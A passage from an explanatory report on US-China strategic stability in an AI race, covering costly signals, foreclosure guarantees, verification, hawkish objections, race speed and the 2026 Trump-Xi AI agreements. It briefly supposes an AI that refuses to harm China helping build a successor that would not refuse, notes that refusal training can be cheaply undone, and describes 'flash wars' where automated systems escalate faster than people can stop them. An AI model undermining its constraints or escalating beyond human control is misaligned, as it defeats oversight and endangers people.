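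Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. The "power shift" problem is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The "type shift" problem is that intentions change, because voters choose new presidents and modest leaders may grow more ambitious once dominance is within reach.

### What would a believable promise cost?

Private assurances cost nothing, so an aggressive government would give them as readily as a peaceful one. Patell and Guest therefore look at costly signals, which convey information or change incentives because they are expensive. In their model, Beijing can't tell which kind of American government it faces. Suppose an aggressive one values dominating China at 100, a peaceful one gains nothing from it, and a preventive war would cost the United States 20. (These numbers are only illustrative.)

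Washington could not reassure Beijing by spending a lot of money up front. An aggressive US government would pay up to 120 to avoid the war and dominate China later, while a peaceful one would pay no more than 20, the cost of the war it wanted to avoid. Spending more than 20 would therefore suggest that Washington was aggressive.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but it has to be huge. If the penalty were 30, an aggressive government would promise restraint, wait until it was strong enough, break the promise and come out 70 ahead. At 100 or more, even an aggressive government would do better to keep its word, so Beijing would no longer need to know which kind of government it was dealing with.

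Penalties that large are hard to find. Leaders usually keep public promises, partly because voters and foreign governments punish those who don't. But American voters might forgive a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments could refuse to cooperate in future, but a country with a decisive strategic advantage might no longer need their cooperation.

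### Taking the option away

The United States could instead try to make itself unable to attack China's survival, an approach Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI that can't design the most threatening weapons, or that refuses to help use them even if the president orders it to. If Beijing were sure the guarantee would hold, it wouldn't matter who was president or how strong the United States had become.

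Nobody knows how to guarantee that an AI won't help harm China. Developers can't yet make AI refuse requests reliably. Research that leads to better medicines or materials may also lead to better weapons. An AI that refused to harm China might still help build a successor that would not refuse.

Washington could also build limits into its weapons. A missile could disable itself on entering Chinese airspace, but then it couldn't be used to retaliate against China. A weapon that fired only after an attack on the United States would avoid that problem, but it would have to detect whether an attack had happened, and each government would have reason to look for ways to fool it.

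Beijing would also have to check that the AI systems it knew about were harmless and that no secret ones existed. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their contribution to a publication by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that governments would accept such checks. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces, whereas a thorough inspection of an AI model could expose its algorithms, training data and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the leading states and companies agree to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by running the two on separate hardware.

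Miles Brundage is more hopeful in the same volume, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips from a few suppliers. Special hardware might eventually confirm some facts about a model without revealing how it works. Such hardware would help Beijing check an agreed limit on American AI, but it couldn't show how a future president would use the AI that the limit allowed.

### Three measures put to the test

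**Writing sovereignty into AI.** Developers publish model specifications, documents that describe how they want their AI to behave. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter and elsewhere. This would be easy to do, but it does little to overcome either obstacle. A new administration could have the rule removed, and anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. The two governments would also disagree about whether an AI that helped defend Taiwan was breaking the rule, because Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory.

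**Giving Congress more control over war.** Presidents have repeatedly used force without asking Congress. In 2011, the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya didn't count as "hostilities" under the law that limits such operations to 60 days. Requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike would help with the type shift problem by making it harder for one ambitious leader to act alone. The wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-run attack might do neither. The rule would also do little about the power shift problem if Congress itself came to favor dominance.

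**Keeping chips abroad.** The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it launched an attack that threatened China's survival, the host could seize or destroy them. This would work whatever the president intended. Chips would also probably hold their value better than money in a world with powerful AI. But the United States would have to put most of its chips at risk, because it could replace a smaller loss quickly. In the earlier estimate for attacks on data centres, a country that lost half its computing power needed only about five months to replace it, because its suppliers kept delivering new chips on schedule. An American government strong enough to overwhelm China might also be able to overwhelm the host, although it would have to attack both at once to keep the chips.

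Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree today to anything as drastic as the chip scheme. They recommend combining several weaker measures, hoping that together they would be enough.

### Why doubt in Beijing helps

Reassuring Beijing is hardest if Chinese leaders are certain that AI can give a country a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States will gain one, and that it will use that advantage to trample them. If they doubt any of these, Washington has less to prove. Suppose being trampled would do China 100 units of harm, while attacking first would do 30 and would definitely prevent it. Attacking would then reduce China's expected harm only if the chance of being trampled were above 30%.

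| Chance that a decisive advantage is possible | Chance that the United States gets it, if it is possible | Chance of trampling above which an attack pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 30% |
| 80% | 80% | 47% |
| 60% | 80% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | An attack never pays |

In the second row, Washington would only have to persuade Beijing that the chance of trampling was below 47 per cent, which is much less than proving good intentions. If the attack had a 50 per cent chance of working, that threshold would rise to 94 per cent.

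A promise might not have to last for ever, either. If China expected to catch up within five years, it would need to trust the United States only for those five years. Far less can change in that time, though a new president could take office.

Attempts at reassurance can also backfire. Patell and Guest suggest ending the Pentagon's power to hide AI-derived weapons programmes from most of Congress, but they admit that announcing this might imply such weapons were coming. Suppose Beijing saw a 30 per cent chance that America would gain a decisive advantage, and a 60 per cent chance that it would then trample China. The overall danger would be 18 per cent. If the announcement raised the first figure to 50 per cent and cut the second to 50 per cent, the overall danger would rise to 25 per cent.

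### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, describes reassurance as one of three ways to prevent an attack. A government can protect its AI so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate so harshly that an attack wouldn't be worth it, or reassure and reward its rival so that holding back looks better.

Protection is expensive whether or not anyone attacks, and it has to cover many targets because an attacker will look for the weakest one. Threats are cheaper for the United States because it already has the forces to carry them out, but they work badly against sabotage that China thinks it can hide. Mueller expects reassurance between Washington and Beijing to be difficult, at least for now. Reputations change slowly, and when a rival's words and actions conflict, people judge it by its actions. He thinks rewards work best when they continue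 for as long as the other side behaves well.

These approaches can conflict. Mueller mentions the idea of deliberately leaving American AI open to attack so that Beijing could punish the United States for misusing it, which would be the opposite of protecting it. Other measures fit any strategy. A better ability to trace cyberattacks would help deter hidden sabotage without giving Beijing anything new to fear. Mueller also advises the leader in AI not to exaggerate the technology's military potential. The Trump administration has done the opposite by calling all AI "super intelligence".

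Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, which relies mostly on protection. It draws on the developments that made the US-Soviet nuclear rivalry more stable. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy doesn't depend on how fast AI develops or who wins the race, which is an advantage when forecasts keep changing.

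In the earlier calculation of when an attack is worthwhile, resilience lowers q, the chance that the attack works, but it doesn't reduce Beijing's fear of American power. Building resilience could even give a Chinese leader who was already considering sabotage a temporary motive to attack before the new defences were ready. Systems that counter Chinese weapons could also alarm Beijing if they made its nuclear missiles less useful.

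Michael Mazarr of RAND puts more weight on promises in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He wants the United States and China to formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, the reverse of MAIM. Each would also keep investing in AI, watch the other's progress closely, and make its society and AI industry harder to damage. He calls the result "Resilient Equilibrium".

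Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would leave either side helpless. If he is right, neither government needs to trust the other very much. But he accepts that a sudden breakthrough could change this, which is when China would have the strongest motive to attack. A formal promise would still be useful before then, because some Americans have openly discussed striking Chinese data centres. The White House could make the promise without sharing any technology.

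### Could the two countries share the gains?

Washington could also offer China part of what AI produces. In the earlier example of a sudden shift in power, the whole stake was worth 10, and fighting was worth 2 to the declining state. If the two states split the stake evenly in the first year, guaranteeing the declining state a sixth of it in every later year would be enough to prevent war. The declining state would accept so little because war would damage it so much. The guarantee would be hard to make, because a stronger United States could stop sharing.

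China would find it easier to trust benefits it could keep. A vaccine formula or a design for a better power plant would stay useful even if relations soured, whereas the owner of an American AI model could cut off China's online access to it. Patell and Guest suggest that American diplomats emphasise shared goals such as curing diseases, which might at least make American progress look less threatening.

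A more radical option is to keep the two countries' AI roughly equal. This would largely remove the power shift problem, and Beijing wouldn't have to trust American intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues have discussed preserving such a balance. But the United States would have to slow down, share technology or sell China more chips, and it would lose some of its protection against a Chinese government that might use the same technology aggressively.

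### The hawkish reply

Hawks would say such offers waste a lead that took years to build. The Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington*, written before the September 2026 summit, argues that decisions on Taiwan, including arms sales, should never serve as bargaining leverage with Beijing. The same argument is easy to extend to AI, because if China learned that talk of war brought concessions, it would have good reason to talk about war more often.

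Some Chinese reactions support this worry. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Patell and Guest also accept that once the United States could make believable promises, rivals might press it for unreasonable ones.

They answer that restraint is meant to help the United States. A preventive war with China would be terrible for Americans even if they won. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace with Moscow rather than to improve its chances in a nuclear war. By showing restraint, the United States would give up only the ability to destroy China as a state, which it may never have and has not said it wants.

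The hawkish argument is much stronger against equalising capabilities than against safety rules. When a lead is only a few months long, giving up a few months may end it. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would affect the race so little that it isn't clear which side they would help.

Beijing's reason to act early would be greatest while the American lead in AI was still growing. Once the United States had a big enough lead, a Chinese attack might be hopeless, as some hawks might argue.

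### Would a faster race be safer?

Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume as Mueller that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when each government is unsure what the other can do. The longer that period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A quicker race would shorten the uncertain period if governments could follow one another's progress through test results and the scale of training.

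Kreps also thinks AGI could help governments avoid war. It might simulate how a blockade or sanctions would unfold and help leaders predict how a rival would probably interpret them. American and Chinese systems could use common methods for such forecasts without sharing secrets. But a government might doubt a forecast that implied it should back down, especially if its rival's AI had produced it.

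Brundage thinks the speed of the race is itself dangerous. Companies in a hurry cut corners, and he notes that outside testing before a release now lasts days or weeks, while two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for months. He worries about first strikes by frightened governments and about "flash wars", in which automated systems respond to each other so fast that fighting escalates before people can stop it. He proposes common safety and security standards, with ways to check that everyone follows them and reasons for countries to join.

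Kreps and Brundage partly address different causes of war. In Fearon's terms, Kreps is concerned with private information, which openness can reduce. Speed worsens another cause, the commitment problem. A very fast American breakthrough might frighten Beijing into acting even if both governments could see everything.

Events have also weakened Kreps's case. In 2025 she assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so racing might have shortened the uncertainty by many years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress in 2026 has been much closer to his forecast, so racing would shorten the uncertainty by less. The race isn't very open either, since the leading American laboratories have better models than they have released.

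Several proposals in 2026 would slow parts of the race. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

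The waiting period would have the most effect when AI was improving fastest. A 90-day wait would extend the time needed to build a successor by half if it otherwise took six months, but would quadruple it if it took one month. This would slow an intelligence explosion just when Beijing had most to fear. Independent testing could also provide some of the openness that Kreps wants.

But the plan would bind only American companies. If the American lead were six months and China didn't slow down, two such delays could use it up. Hawks would object strongly to losing the lead, but the loss would give Beijing less reason to attack and might also persuade it that it only had to wait.

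### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

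The American and Chinese announcements used different names for the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the Chinese one uses "AI" throughout. The difference probably matters little in practice.

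The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. China's account was more general, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

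| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue, meeting next by November | An "AI" dialogue, meeting next in November |
| Incidents (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| General rules (November) | Trump said some joint guardrails were needed, without details | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" |
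| Military decisions (November) | Bessent said humans must always be involved | No written statement mentions this |

None of this commits either government to much. The dialogue obliges them to exchange views. Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how human control of military AI would work. Part of the idea dates from 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

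Human control would reduce the risk of a flash war if both militaries maintained it. It wouldn't solve the commitment problem, because an American president could keep people in charge of every decision and still use a decisive strategic advantage against China. Neither government has promised to slow its AI development, share the gains or leave the other's data centres alone.

Washington's other actions were less reassuring. It tightened restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). If Mueller is right that governments trust actions over words, Beijing will have paid more attention to those restrictions than to what Washington said. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump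 also rejected global regulation of AI that week, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. Xi's position is easier to take because the rules would mostly restrain the country that is ahead.

The incident channel could still be useful in a crisis. If a fault ruined a large American training run and engineers suspected Chinese hackers, Beijing could use the channel to deny involvement, and Washington could use it to ask for help in finding the cause. But American officials would have little reason to believe a denial from people they had never dealt with. *Before the first AI crisis*, by Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology, therefore urges the two governments to get into the habit of talking before anything goes wrong.
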